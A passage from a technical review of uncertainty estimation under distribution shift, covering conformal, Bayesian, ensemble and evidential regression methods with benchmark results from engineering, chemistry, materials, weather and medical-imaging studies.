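The twelve methods, which all produced 95% intervals, include a Gaussian process, a Bayesian neural network trained by variational inference, dropout and an ensemble of five networks. NGBoost uses boosted trees to predict a mean and a standard deviation, and three other methods predict the two ends of the interval directly. The remaining four are conformal. Split conformal prediction puts an interval of constant width around the predictions of boosted trees, while conformalised quantile regression (CQR) starts with an interval of varying width and adjusts it on calibration data. The other two are a conformal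 Gaussian process and a weighted version of CQR.

Lawal and colleagues tuned every method using training-side data only, since an engineer has no results from the new conditions when choosing the settings. They selected the settings with the lowest average Winkler score. This score is the width of the interval, plus 40 times the distance to the nearer end if the true value falls outside it. An interval 10 MPa wide that misses by 1 MPa scores 50. They repeated each run five times with different splits and starting weights.

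### Coverage at each level

The table gives average coverage over the seven datasets. The last column gives the average interval width under hard shift, as a multiple of the target's full range.

| Method | No shift | Soft shift | Soft shift, worst subgroup | Hard shift | Width, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 79% | 70% | 0.56 |
| Bayesian network | 96% | 90% | 81% | 54% | 0.29 |
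| Dropout | 96% | 93% | 85% | 65% | 0.31 |
| Deep ensemble | 96% | 91% | 81% | 60% | 0.41 |
| NGBoost | 88% | 81% | 72% | 40% | 0.15 |
| Quantile forest | 93% | 92% | 87% | 55% | 0.26 |
| Boosted quantile trees | 81% | 81% | 72% | 48% | 0.25 |
| Quantile network | 90% | 85% | 77% | 46% | 0.27 |
| Split conformal | 96% | 89% | 79% | 48% | 0.22 |
| CQR | 96% | 91% | 83% | 56% | 0.31 |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 90% | 75% | 0.67 |
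| Weighted CQR (answered points) | 96% | 95% | 91% | 88% | 0.36 |

When the test data were not shifted, the conformal methods covered at least 94.6% of test points on every dataset. The Bayesian network, dropout and the ensemble came close to this coverage, although they do not guarantee it.

Under soft shift, average coverage fell only a little for most methods, but the average does not show where the misses occur. Lawal and colleagues divided each test set into three to five groups, by age or humidity for example, and recorded the lowest coverage among them. For most methods it was 5 to 10 percentage points below the average. On three datasets the groups are bands of the shift variable itself, so they directly show how coverage changes as conditions become less familiar. Chance explains part of this gap. With four groups of 100 points and a true coverage of 95% in each, the lowest of the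 four averages about 93%. The gap was smallest for the conformal Gaussian process and weighted CQR, whose intervals respond to the shift.

Under hard shift, the 11 methods that always return a finite interval covered between 40% and 75% of test points. The kind of shift mattered more than the method. Coverage averaged 46% on the five extrapolation datasets and 81% on the two datasets with a changed relation. The methods' Winkler rankings did not differ consistently in a statistical test, although seven datasets are too few to detect a modest difference.

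Coverage fell most where prediction error grew most. The typical error grew by a factor of 1.4 for the power plant, 3.6 for concrete and 70 for yachts. Across all combinations of method and dataset, the growth in error had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the loss of coverage. However, split conformal prediction, NGBoost and the quantile forest had the smallest errors under hard shift but covered only 40% to 55% of the true values, because their intervals hardly widened.

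The air-quality sensor is the benchmark's only field deployment over time. In one run that scored every hour after 1 December, the ensemble's monthly coverage was 77% to 84% from December to March, and the Gaussian process's was 69% to 74%. All the methods in this run covered 93% to 97% of held-out hours from the earlier period. Coverage dropped as soon as winter began, so tests on the autumn data did not reveal the drop in advance.

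### Three ways in which intervals fail

Tree models repeat the last value they learned once an input leaves the training range. In the energy data, heating load rises with glazing area. The quantile forest and CQR predicted an average of 22.8 kWh/m² for 40% glazing, the same value they had learned for 25%, while the observed average was 25.4. Their intervals did not shift either. Coverage was 2% to 4% for all the tree-based methods that always answer, and 0% on the yacht data, where resistance rises steeply with speed. Conformal calibration cannot fix this, because it widens the intervals by an amount measured at 25% glazing or below.

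Gaussian processes achieve higher coverage by widening their intervals, and the kernel determines by how much. Lawal and colleagues first used a kernel that assumes a very smooth function. On the naval data, the resulting intervals covered every test point but were uselessly wide, at about twice the target's entire range. Tuning replaced this kernel with one that allows rougher functions, and coverage fell from 100% to 80% for the Gaussian process and to 54% for its conformal version. On the energy data, tuning raised coverage instead, from 8% to 48% for the Gaussian process and from 25% to 72% for the conformal version. The training data don't show which kernel gives intervals of the right width outside the training range.

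The width of an ensemble's intervals tracks its errors well, with a median rank correlation of 0.65, but the intervals do not widen enough, so coverage was only 60%. For the tree models that predict quantiles, the median correlation was only 0.22 to 0.23, and for split conformal prediction it was about zero. The ensemble also extrapolated better on the energy data, where it continued the trend and predicted 24.5. Averaged over the datasets, though, it had one of the largest errors under hard shift, because continuing a trend can also lead to badly wrong predictions.

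### Weighted conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction treats all calibration points alike. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, showed how to give more weight to those that resemble the new data. For a 95% interval, the method works as follows:

1. For each input x, find the ratio w(x) of its density in the new data to its density in the calibration data.
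2. Compute the calibration errors as usual.
3. For a new input x, give calibration error i the share w(xᵢ) / (Σ w(xⱼ) + w(x)), where the sum runs over the calibration points.
4. Give the remaining share, w(x) / (Σ w(xⱼ) + w(x)), to an imaginary infinite error, because the new point's own error is unknown.
5. Add up the shares, starting with the smallest error, until they reach 95%. The error at that point sets the width of the interval.

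If the ratio is known and the relation between input and target has not changed, the interval covers the true value at least 95% of the time on average. With equal weights, the method is ordinary split conformal prediction.

Suppose a laboratory has 100 calibration specimens, of which 80 are young and 20 old, and 80% of its new specimens are old. Each calibration specimen is weighted by its age group's share of the new specimens divided by that group's share of the calibration set. This gives 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for young specimens and 0.8/0.2 = 4 for old ones, so the calibration weights add up to 100. For a new old specimen, the infinite error gets 4/104, or 3.8%, of the total weight. The finite errors get more than 95%, so the 95% interval is finite.

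Now suppose only 10 of the 100 calibration specimens are old, but 90% of the specimens to be predicted are. Each old specimen then has a weight of 9 and each of the others a weight of 1/9, so the calibration weights again add up to 100. When the specimen to be predicted is old, the infinite error has 9/109, or 8.3%, of the total weight. The finite errors therefore cannot reach 95%, and the method abstains by returning an infinite interval. At the 95% level, this happens whenever the weight of the specimen to be predicted exceeds 1/19 of the total calibration weight.

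The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², is a common measure of how much calibration data remains useful. It is 31 in the laboratory with 20 old specimens and 12 in the laboratory with 10. For comparison, an unweighted 95% interval requires at least 19 calibration points.

The user rarely knows the ratio but can estimate it from inputs alone. A classifier is trained to distinguish old inputs from new ones, and an input with predicted probability p of being new gets the weight p/(1 − p). Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on 1,503 measurements of noise from wing sections. They shifted two of the five inputs by resampling the test data and averaged the results over 5,000 random splits. Ordinary 90% intervals covered 82.2% of the shifted points. Weighted intervals covered 90.8% with the exact ratio and 91.0% with estimated ones. Coverage varied more between splits than it did without a shift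 because the effective sample size was smaller.

*Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) gives an exact condition for how fast this variation shrinks. Normally, quadrupling the calibration data halves the typical error in coverage. This holds for weighted intervals only if the average squared ratio over the calibration distribution is finite. In the laboratory with 20 old specimens, that average is 3.25, so 100 specimens count as about 31. If very large ratios are common enough to make the average infinite, the error shrinks more slowly, and in one such case halving it takes eight times as much data.

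### When the weighted method abstained

The table shows what weighted CQR did on the engineering data. Coverage counts only the points for which it returned a finite interval.

| Dataset | Soft: effective sample size | Soft: abstained | Soft: coverage | Hard: effective sample size | Hard: abstained | Hard: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 38 | 26% | 95% | 60 | 97% | 67% |
| Energy | 12 | 54% | 94% | 47 | 100% | none answered |
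| Power plant | 172 | 0% | 97% | 46 | 95% | 93% |
| Yacht | 7 | 76% | 90% | 10 | 100% | none answered |
| Naval | 130 | 0% | 94% | 86 | 100% | none answered |
| Jet engines | 203 | 1% | 96% | 367 | 37% | 97% |
| Air quality | 125 | 0% | 97% | 33 | 68% | 95% |

Under soft shift, abstention was common only where the effective sample size was below about 40. Errors in the estimated weights do not explain these abstentions. Lawal and colleagues had created the shift themselves in six of the datasets, so they knew the exact ratio. With exact weights, the method abstained slightly more often, on 28% of points instead of 26%. Coverage on these datasets was 91% for ordinary CQR and 95% for weighted CQR. This comparison is biased towards the weighted method, because ordinary CQR also had to produce intervals for the points on which the weighted method abstained.

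Under hard shift, the method abstained on 85% of points on average, and on 98% in the five extrapolation datasets. It abstained every time on the naval data, even though the effective sample size there was 86, so a small effective sample size is not the main reason. When no ship in the training data sailed faster than 21 knots, a classifier can easily recognise 25 knots as new. The new point then gets more weight than all the calibration points combined, and the method rightly abstains.

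The few finite intervals it did return were not always reliable. On concrete, it returned them for about eight specimens per run, and only 67% contained the true strength. The classifier had given these specimens moderate weights even though all of them were older than any in the training data.

The weights cannot correct for a changed relation between input and target, because they depend only on the inputs. Suppose a sensor reading of 100 meant 2 mg/m³ of carbon monoxide in autumn but means 3 in winter, while the distribution of readings stays the same. Every weight is then 1, the effective sample size is as large as possible, and the method returns the autumn interval. In the air-quality data, each input was outside its training range for at most 1.6% of the test points. Weighted CQR answered 32% of the air-quality points and 63% of the jet-engine points, with good coverage of 95% and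 97%. But no guarantee applied, and a larger change in the relation could have produced the same weights and much lower coverage.

### Calibration and tuning on the training side

Exchangeability can also fail without any shift. The jet-engine data contain many measurements of each engine. When Lawal and colleagues randomly assigned individual measurements to training and calibration, the same engines appeared in both, and the calibration errors were too small. Split conformal prediction then covered 90% of the measurements from new engines, compared with 96% when they kept each engine's data together. The random split also made the intervals about a quarter narrower, so they looked better when judged by width alone.

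Tuning had a similar limitation. Across 280 runs, the improvement in Winkler score on the training side had a rank correlation of 0.33 with the improvement on unshifted test data, and 0.40 under soft shift. Under hard shift, the correlation was 0.04, and the tuned settings beat the defaults in 49% of runs. For the conformal Gaussian process, tuning the kernel improved the score by 60% on the energy data but worsened it by 419% on the naval data.

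This happens because settings that behave almost identically inside the training range can differ greatly beyond it, so validation data from inside the range cannot show which one extrapolates correctly. Giving more weight to the validation points closest to the new conditions does not help either, because that requires the same density ratio, which has no finite value where there are no training data.

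### Cheaper ensembles under a milder shift

The California housing test by Blørstad and colleagues used a milder shift, since only about half of the test rows contained the extreme values that were absent from the training data. Each ensemble had ten members.

With the target scaled from 0 to 1, the shift raised the typical error from about 0.10 to 0.18 for BatchEnsemble and the deep ensemble, and to 0.54 for dropout and the single network. Yet the single network had the best calibration score on this dataset, with and without the shift. All the models' intervals had been too wide on familiar data, and the single network's were narrower because they left out epistemic uncertainty. Coverage also counts every miss equally, however large, so a model can make a few enormous errors and still have a good calibration score.

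The ensembles were more useful for ranking predictions. When Blørstad and colleagues started with the most certain cases and gradually added the rest, the errors of both ensembles rose steadily on familiar data and followed a similar pattern under the shift. They also forecast daily minimum temperatures in Melbourne, training on earlier years and testing on later ones. The single network's error fell as less certain forecasts were added, so its uncertainty ranked them in the wrong order, while both ensembles generally ranked them correctly. BatchEnsemble therefore keeps the main strength of a deep ensemble while using fewer computing resources. But the shifts in these tests were milder than the extrapolation in the engineering benchmark, so the results do not show whether BatchEnsemble would fail less there.

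### A prior that depends on the test input

In an ordinary Bayesian network, the distribution over weights is the same for every new input. Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, propose a prior that changes with the input x* for which the user wants a prediction:

p(θ | x₁, …, x_N, x*) ∝ exp( ∫ [Σ ln p(y | xᵢ, θ) + ln p(y | x*, θ)] dy )

Their motivating case is a feature that never varies in training. If every concrete specimen cured at 20 °C, a model cannot separate the effect of temperature from the baseline strength, but a prediction for 5 °C depends on that effect. An exact Bayesian posterior would already give a wide interval, because it leaves the temperature effect as uncertain as it was under the prior. A new prior is therefore more likely to help when the inference method is approximate and loses this uncertainty.

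The formula also does not obviously widen predictions in regression. Slavutsky and Blei use a Gaussian with variance 1 and integrate y over a finite range. The integral reduces to a penalty on predictions far from the middle of that range, and including x* adds another such penalty. In a linear model, this narrows the prior for the prediction at x*, so any extra width must come from other parts of the method.

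Slavutsky and Blei train a network on simulated shifts. They draw small random samples from the training data and treat each as a test set from a slightly different population. The network learns to output a distribution over the predictor's last-layer weights for any input, and an extra penalty encourages similar performance across the samples. They prove that, with enough samples, at least one will probably resemble the real test data, provided the training data include every kind of input in the test data.

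The number of samples needed can be very large. If 10% of the training specimens are old, only about 7 in a million samples of 20 specimens will be at least half old. The regression experiments used only 30 samples of 20 points or 10 samples of 50.

In a simulation, Slavutsky and Blei trained models on 500 noisy points from the line y = x, with x between 0 and 0.5, and tested them with x between 0 and 1. The noise increased with x. Their method had a typical error of 0.068, compared with 0.081, 0.110 and 0.488 for three methods that use the distance to the training data or the density of that data. If the noise has a standard deviation of x/10, even perfect predictions would have an error of 0.058. In the plots, only the new method's uncertainty band widened as the noise did. SNGP had the largest error, although it had been among the best methods in the simulations by Wizgall and colleagues,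 so results can depend heavily on the setup.

Slavutsky and Blei also split each of three real datasets (Boston housing, concrete and wine) into two clusters. One cluster supplied 90% of the training data and the other 90% of the test data. The new method's typical error was the lowest, or about tied for lowest, on all three datasets. But they do not report coverage or interval widths for regression, so these tests show better predictions under a shift but not whether the uncertainty estimates are reliable.

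### What is impossible and what is only unsolved

Two kinds of concrete could harden identically for 28 days, then reach 48 MPa and 70 MPa at 90 days. A model trained only on the first 28 days has the same data for both, so it must give both the same interval. That interval can include both values, but a third kind of concrete could have a strength outside any finite interval. Therefore, no method can guarantee coverage beyond the training range from the training data alone. For the same reason, unlabelled sensor readings are not enough to detect a change in how the readings relate to the predicted quantity if the distribution of the readings stays the same.

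A guarantee requires information from outside the training data. Lawal and colleagues suggest physical constraints, such as a rule that resistance rises with speed, or a few labelled measurements under the new conditions. Without either, the user can abstain and rely on a safety margin or further tests.

Under soft shift, by contrast, relevant calibration data exist but are scarce, so weighted conformal prediction often abstains by returning an infinite interval. *Finite-Sample Optimal Conformal Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* (Li, 2026) proves that a randomised form of the method gives the shortest average intervals of all methods that keep the guarantee for every dataset to which the weighting argument applies. In the laboratory with 10 old specimens, this optimal method would still return an infinite interval for an old specimen 39% of the time. Avoiding these infinite intervals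 therefore requires a weaker guarantee or further assumptions, for example that the errors change smoothly with age.

*KMM-CP*, a 2026 method by Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, takes such an approach. It caps the weights and makes no prediction for new inputs that have too few similar calibration points. In molecule classification tests, it more than halved the gap between stated and actual coverage compared with existing methods. Its theoretical bound on the coverage error contains a term of at least 5/√n, where n is the effective sample size. At n = 100 this term is 0.5, so the bound guarantees almost nothing for samples as small as those in the engineering benchmark.

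It is also unknown how many labels are needed to correct the intervals after a relation changes. Adaptive conformal methods widen or narrow the intervals as true values arrive, and Lawal and colleagues propose the air-quality data as a test for these methods. A single rescaling factor might be enough for ensembles, but Lawal and colleagues did not test one. A factor measured on familiar data will probably be too small, as the corrections in the image benchmark by Gustafsson and colleagues were. A few labelled measurements from the new conditions would provide a better estimate, at least while those conditions last.

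## Field studies that put evidential regression to work

The engineering benchmark by Lawal and colleagues left out DER, but researchers in chemistry, materials science, weather prediction and medicine have tried it on their own data. In several chemistry tests, DER ranked predictions by error better than an ensemble did when the test data resembled the training data, but it lost this advantage on unfamiliar structures. Few of the studies report how often DER's intervals contained the true value.

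### Molecular properties

Chemists use neural networks to predict properties such as solubility, so they can choose which molecules to make or test. Soleimany, Amini and colleagues (*Evidential Deep Learning for Guided Molecular Property Prediction and Discovery*, 2021) added DER's outputs and loss to a network that reads a molecule as a graph of atoms and bonds. Three of DER's four inventors took part, so the test was not independent. The team compared DER with an ensemble of five networks and with five dropout runs, using only the epistemic variance from each method.

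The table gives the typical error on all test molecules, then the error on the 5% with the lowest uncertainty. If the uncertainty estimates rank the molecules well, the second error is much lower than the first.

| Property | Dropout | Ensemble | DER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solubility | 0.68 → 0.53 | 0.65 → 0.45 | 0.66 → 0.22 |
| Solvation energy | 1.00 → 0.75 | 0.94 → 0.27 | 0.96 → 0.38 |
| Lipophilicity | 0.55 → 0.49 | 0.53 → 0.36 | 0.55 → 0.50 |
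| Atomisation energy | 118 → 73 | 112 → 69 | 115 → 10 |

DER's ranking was excellent for solubility and atomisation energy but nearly uninformative for lipophilicity, where the ensemble did much better. Soleimany and colleagues also count solvation energy in DER's favour, although the ensemble had the lower average error. That dataset has only about 640 molecules, so the most certain 5% of a test set is about three molecules and the difference is within the noise.

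On two larger datasets, DER's uncertainty had a rank correlation with error of 0.16 and 0.47, compared with 0.04 and 0.24 for the ensemble. In a further test, with a network that uses the three-dimensional positions of the atoms, DER again ranked its errors better but was less accurate overall. Its average error over all molecules was 0.0298, 46% higher than the ensemble's 0.0204. On the most certain 5%, its error was 0.0112, against 0.0129 for the ensemble. The ensemble would therefore be the better choice when every molecule needs a prediction, though DER might be preferable when it is enough to use only the most certain few.

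Soleimany and colleagues also report that DER was calibrated at least as well as the ensemble. They tested this by treating each method's uncertainty as the variance of a Gaussian around the prediction. But the ensemble's variance included only the disagreement between its networks, not measurement noise, so its intervals should be too narrow wherever the noise is large. In simulations by Meinert and colleagues, DER's epistemic uncertainty included most of the noise. This makes it a worse measure of what the model does not know, but it also widens DER's intervals, which helps DER in this comparison.

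A more recent paper, *Adapting Evidential Neural Networks to Test-Time Neighbor Fusion Improves Molecular Property Prediction* (2026), reports actual coverage for an evidential network and an ensemble of five ordinary networks that also had no noise output. On datasets where similar molecules tend to have similar properties, the evidential network's 90% intervals covered only 41% to 81% of the true values. Its coverage was lowest for acidity, the only dataset on which the ensemble came close to 90%, with 84%. The paper still concludes that the evidential uncertainty is more reliable overall, and the method needs only one trained model. However, being more reliable than this ensemble is a low standard if the evidential network's 90% intervals can miss more than half of the true values.

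All of the 2021 benchmarks used random splits, so the test molecules resembled the training molecules. Soleimany and colleagues also applied DER to a separate library of drugs, and a plot showed higher uncertainty in some regions with few training molecules, but they did not measure how well the uncertainty tracked errors on unfamiliar molecules. A harder test uses molecules whose core structures, called scaffolds, differ from those in the training set. In *MUBen* (2023), a benchmark with such splits, only ensembles and, for regression, dropout consistently improved on an ordinary network.

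### Atomic forces on unfamiliar structures

Simulating how a material's atoms move requires the force on every atom at every step. Quantum-mechanical calculations of these forces are slow, so researchers train networks to approximate the results. A simulation can drift into structures unlike the training data, where wrong forces may push atoms through each other or tear molecules apart.

*Single-model uncertainty quantification in neural network potentials* (Tan, Urata and colleagues, 2023) compared ensembles with three methods that need only one network: DER, a density model, and a Gaussian network that outputs a mean and a variance. The density model, like the density rule in the image benchmark, assigns high uncertainty to structures whose internal features are rare in the training data.

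| Material | Training structures | Test structures | How DER compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten organic molecules | 1,000 per molecule, from simulations | 1,000 per molecule, from the same simulations | best ranking of errors |
| Ammonia | 78, with energies of 0–5 kcal/mol | 200, with energies of 0–100 kcal/mol | behind the ensemble and the density model |
| Silica glass | 1,590, from heating, cooling and deformation | 402, many with much higher energies and forces | arguably the worst ranking |

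For the organic molecules, Tan and colleagues measured the probability that a structure with a large error receives higher uncertainty than one with a small error, counting any error outside the smallest 20% as large. This probability averaged 0.854 for DER, 0.819 for the Gaussian network, 0.801 for the ensemble and 0.766 for the density model. DER beat the ensemble on nine of the ten molecules. Dividing the errors at the median instead gave almost the same result.

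DER's uncertainty estimates were more reliable as a ranking than as magnitudes. DER had the best average on every measure except calibration, and its estimates spanned eight orders of magnitude. Tan and colleagues explain that training had driven ν, α − 1 and β close to zero. DER's epistemic variance is β/(ν(α − 1)), so small changes in a near-zero denominator change the variance enormously. If all three quantities are 0.01, the variance is 100. If ν and α − 1 fall to 0.001 while β stays the same, it is 10,000.

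The ammonia test was much further from the training data, since only 10 of its 200 structures had energies within the training range. DER still ranked the errors fairly well, but the ensemble and the density model did better on all four measures, including calibration. The Gaussian network, which had come second on the organic molecules, came last. On silica glass, every method ranked errors reasonably well, and the best method depended on the measure. Tan and colleagues conclude from the uncertainty scores and the ensemble's better accuracy that DER was not the preferable choice in any of the three cases.

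Both unfamiliar test sets came from earlier computer searches for structures with high predicted uncertainty, so they are demanding but not a random sample of the structures a simulation would encounter.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as noise in these datasets. Tan and colleagues treat the calculated forces as noise-free, so all of the uncertainty should be epistemic, and the Gaussian network's variance must describe the model's own errors. Dai, Adhikari and Wen (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation in Atomistic Machine Learning*, instead count the approximations in the quantum calculations as a source of aleatoric uncertainty. Repeating such a calculation gives essentially the same answer, so these approximations cause a consistent error rather than scatter. No method trained only on the calculated forces can detect that error, and good coverage of the calculated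 values does not guarantee good coverage of the real ones.

### Weather and wildfire

*Evidential Deep Learning* (2023) compares evidential networks with ensembles on two problems in earth-system science: a regression problem, predicting surface-layer fluxes (exchanges between the ground and the air above it), and a classification problem, identifying types of winter precipitation such as rain or snow. It reports that evidential networks are about as accurate as standard methods while robustly quantifying both kinds of uncertainty.

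Flux data can support the claim about accuracy and could also show whether the total uncertainty matches the errors. The claim about both kinds of uncertainty is harder to test because the same weather never occurs twice, so nobody can repeat an observation to find out how much of the spread is noise.

*Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (Kondylatos, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2025) used Bayesian networks and ensembles to predict fires around the Mediterranean. It did not test DER, and it predicted categories instead of numbers, but it did test the models under a realistic change of conditions by training them on data from 2006 to 2019 and testing them on 2021 and 2022. Compared with an ordinary network, the best model improved a combined score for missed fires and false alarms by 2.3% and reduced the calibration error by 2.1%.

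As the forecast lengthened from one day to ten, aleatoric uncertainty rose and epistemic uncertainty stayed about the same. The rise is expected because older weather data are less useful for predicting whether a fire will start. Epistemic uncertainty would be expected to hold steady because each forecast length had its own model trained on the same fires. The two estimates carried largely the same information in easy cases but differed more in difficult ones.

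The good calibration applies only to the mix of cases in the dataset, which has two examples without a fire for every fire. In the full records, fires make up about 5 in 10 million cases. A 50% chance of fire from a model calibrated on the dataset therefore corresponds to a chance of roughly one in a million at the real frequency. The forecast can still rank places by danger, but users have to correct the probabilities before reading them literally.

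### Medical scans and pulse signals

*ELECTRIC*, from August 2026, uses DER to reconstruct low-dose CT scans. The network produces an initial image and an epistemic uncertainty for each pixel. The final image stays close to the initial one where the uncertainty is low and relies more on the X-ray measurements where it is high.

The model was trained on 72 image slices from seven patients and tested on 17 slices from two others. In a typical test slice, the rank correlation between epistemic uncertainty and error was 0.32 (range 0.22 to 0.40). The most certain 20% of pixels had an average error 42% below that of the whole image. Uncertainty was highest along the boundaries of organs and other structures, where errors also tend to be large, so a simple edge detector might find many of the same pixels. The study includes no comparison with an ensemble or dropout.

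*ELECTRIC* did not test coverage and calls its estimate an "error-predictive epistemic-uncertainty surrogate". That description is much more cautious than the 2021 molecular paper, which presented DER's predictions as calibrated. It fits the evidence better, because a correlation of 0.32 supports a claim about the order of the errors but not their size. The test patients were new, but their scans came from the same collection and the X-ray measurements were simulated in the same way, so the test does not cover a new hospital or scanner.

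An estimate like this can still be useful. With DER's uncertainty, the final images had a typical error of 0.0146, compared with 0.0156 when the network's proposal had the same influence everywhere. The proposal alone had an error of 0.0148, so the gain in accuracy was small. The uncertainty helped more when the researcher deliberately gave the proposal far too much influence. In one test of this kind, the error was 0.0173 with DER's uncertainty and 0.0200 without it.

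Bench, Pfeffer and colleagues (2025) estimated blood pressure from photoplethysmography, the light signal a smartwatch uses to measure the pulse. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification Techniques in Deep Learning*, they compared ensembles, dropout, quantile regression, conformal prediction and several kinds of recalibration, but not DER. The best method depended on the evaluation metric and on whether they assessed the test set as a whole or in small groups.

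The groups matter because a doctor may act on one or two readings from a single patient, and good overall coverage can hide poor coverage for the patients who most need attention.

### What λ changes

In practice, DER's penalty weight, λ, controls the width of the intervals. When Soleimany and colleagues increased it, their models went from overconfident to underconfident. On three of the four small datasets, at least one value of λ gave better calibration than the ensemble. No value did so on the fourth, atomisation energy, for which DER had ranked the errors best.

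They measured these effects on the test molecules, then chose λ = 0.2 as the default for their other experiments. A user has to choose λ without knowing the test answers, so the published calibration is probably somewhat optimistic. The ranking is less of a concern, because the errors of the most certain predictions hardly changed when λ was adjusted slightly.

A value that works on one problem may fail on another. Amini and colleagues used 0.01 for the cubic curve and 0.1 for indoor depth, while both the molecular and the atomic-force studies used 0.2. Evidential classifiers have a similar setting, and *Winter Precipitation Type Diagnosis and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) uses an automated search to choose it, noting that the best value can vary considerably between applications.

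*UQ for Credit Risk Management* (Dhiman, 2023) reports a case in which tuning did not help ordinary DER. The task was to predict how much of a defaulted loan the lender would recover, using about 23,000 loans made between 2007 and 2014. Dhiman compared ordinary DER with a version that replaces the Gaussian with a Weibull distribution, which allows only positive values and can be lopsided, but included no ensemble or dropout baseline. After a search for the best penalty weight, ordinary DER had a typical error of 9.2 percentage points, compared with 6.4 for the Weibull version.

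Ordinary DER also gave an infinite uncertainty for a significant number of loans, probably because α came so close to 1 that the computer rounded α − 1 to zero, and the variance formulas divide by that number. Removing the penalty did not improve the predictions, and the errors on the training loans were as large as those on the test loans. The network had failed to learn the task, so the difficulty of tuning the penalty weight λ, which Dhiman blames, cannot be the whole explanation.

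The Weibull version also had a better negative log-likelihood (2.31 against 2.76). But the formula Dhiman prints for it omits a logarithm, and if the code did too, the two values are not comparable.

### What recalibration can repair

After training, Tan and colleagues recalibrated each method by replacing its uncertainty U with a variance aU + b, choosing a and b to give the best NLL on validation structures. On the organic molecules, this gave DER the best NLL of the four methods, even though its raw estimates were not the best calibrated. DER's uncertainties already ranked its predictions well by error, so correcting their scale was enough.

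On ammonia, DER still performed worse than the ensemble and the density model after the same correction. The validation set was 16 structures from the low-energy training data, which contain no information about how large the errors become at 100 kcal/mol. This kind of correction also cannot improve the ranking of the estimates. Choi and colleagues recalibrated DER, dropout and ensembles on held-out data, but the confidence scores of all three still fell within a narrow range, which made the methods overconfident. DER's scores separated accurate predictions from inaccurate ones only to a limited extent.

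DER's epistemic uncertainty can also be unstable during training, which rescaling does not address. In *ELECTRIC*, its pattern across the image changed from one stage of training to the next. To stabilise it, *ELECTRIC* averaged the predictions and uncertainties of eight versions of the network saved late in training. This requires only one training run, but it needs eight predictions per image, compared with five for the usual ensemble, so it loses the speed that was DER's main advantage.

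### Why the fields disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of test data. DER did best when the test structures came from the same source as the training structures. In that case, the network has seen similar inputs and can learn which kinds tend to produce large errors. It has no such examples for high-energy ammonia, so its uncertainty there depends on how it extrapolates.

Noise may explain another part. Many of DER's best results are on calculated quantities, such as atomisation energies and atomic forces, which have almost no random noise. If all of the error comes from the model, it is correct to attribute all of it to ignorance. DER's epistemic variance hardly separated good predictions from bad ones for lipophilicity, which is measured in the laboratory. But solubility is also measured, and DER ranked those errors very well, so noise is not a complete explanation.

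The networks in the competing ensembles of the molecular and atomic-force studies had no variance output, unlike those in the deep ensembles that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed. Adding that output would probably have widened the ensembles' intervals on noisy data. The 2021 study used only five dropout runs, which give a very rough estimate of a variance.

A field study can show whether a method's total uncertainty is useful for a particular kind of data, and it can reveal practical failures, such as infinite variances, that a small simulation might miss. It usually cannot show whether the epistemic part is correct, because the true division between noise and ignorance is unknown. Even the calculated forces allow only a partial check. They have almost no noise, so a good method should estimate almost no aleatoric uncertainty for them, but the correct epistemic variance at each structure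 is still unknown.

It is also hard to tell which feature of a study produced its result. Between the organic molecules and ammonia, the training set shrank from 1,000 structures to 78, the material changed, and the test structures moved outside the training range. Any of these changes could explain why DER lost its lead. A clearer test would train DER and a full deep ensemble on the same molecules twice, once with a random split and once with whole families of molecules held out, and choose λ without using the test set.

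## Tests by use: spotting unfamiliar inputs, choosing data and declining to answer

Outside simulations, nobody knows the true epistemic uncertainty of a prediction, and researchers disagree even about how to define it. *Position*, a 2025 paper on chatbots by Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, gives an example. Suppose the data leave only two possible models of a yes-or-no outcome, one predicting yes with certainty and the other predicting no with certainty. Epistemic uncertainty is then as high as it can be if it means disagreement between models, but close to zero if it means the number of models still possible. Many researchers avoid this question by testing whether an epistemic estimate is useful for a task.

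### Three tasks that need only a ranking

Most papers use one of three tasks:

- **OOD detection:** The user flags every input whose uncertainty is above a threshold. The usual score is the probability that an unfamiliar input receives higher uncertainty than a familiar one, where 0.5 is chance.
- **Active learning:** The user picks the most uncertain inputs from an unlabelled pool, obtains their labels and retrains the model, usually several times. The score is the accuracy of the retrained models.
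- **Selective prediction:** The model answers only the inputs with the lowest uncertainty. The score is the average error on the answered inputs, usually averaged over all possible shares of answers.

All three tests depend only on the order of the uncertainty estimates. Suppose three familiar inputs have predicted standard deviations of 1, 2 and 3, and two unfamiliar ones have 2.5 and 4. There are six ways to pair a familiar input with an unfamiliar one, and the unfamiliar input has the higher value in five of them, so the detection score is 0.83. Dividing all five values by 100 leaves the score at 0.83 but makes the prediction intervals 100 times narrower.

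*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best ranking also differs between tasks. For OOD detection, it depends only on how common an input is in the unfamiliar data compared with the training data. The target doesn't affect this ranking, so an input can be unfamiliar and still easy to predict, for example if a straight-line relation continues beyond the training range. For selective prediction, the best ranking is by expected error, whether noise or ignorance causes it. For active learning, the best ranking is by how much a new label would reduce the error across all future inputs. Testing a concrete recipe that nobody uses would hardly help, even if the model is very uncertain about it.

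### Measuring the avoidable part of the error

Paplhám and colleagues propose judging epistemic estimates by regret, the amount by which a prediction's expected loss exceeds that of the best possible prediction. With squared error, regret is the squared distance between the prediction and the true average. If concrete from one recipe has an average strength of 40 MPa and a noise variance of 4, a prediction of 43 has an expected squared error of 13, of which 9 is regret. For an exact Bayesian model, the epistemic variance equals the expected regret, so the test compares the variance with the quantity it should predict.

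In a one-dimensional regression example, the true curve, the noise and the density of the training data were known exactly. The curve oscillated quickly on the left, the data were sparse near the middle, and the noise was strongest on the right. A model was fitted to 50 points, and the 20% of inputs that ranked highest for each task were selected. The selections for expected error and for regret had about 41% of their inputs in common. The selection for expected error shared almost no inputs with those for OOD detection and active learning.

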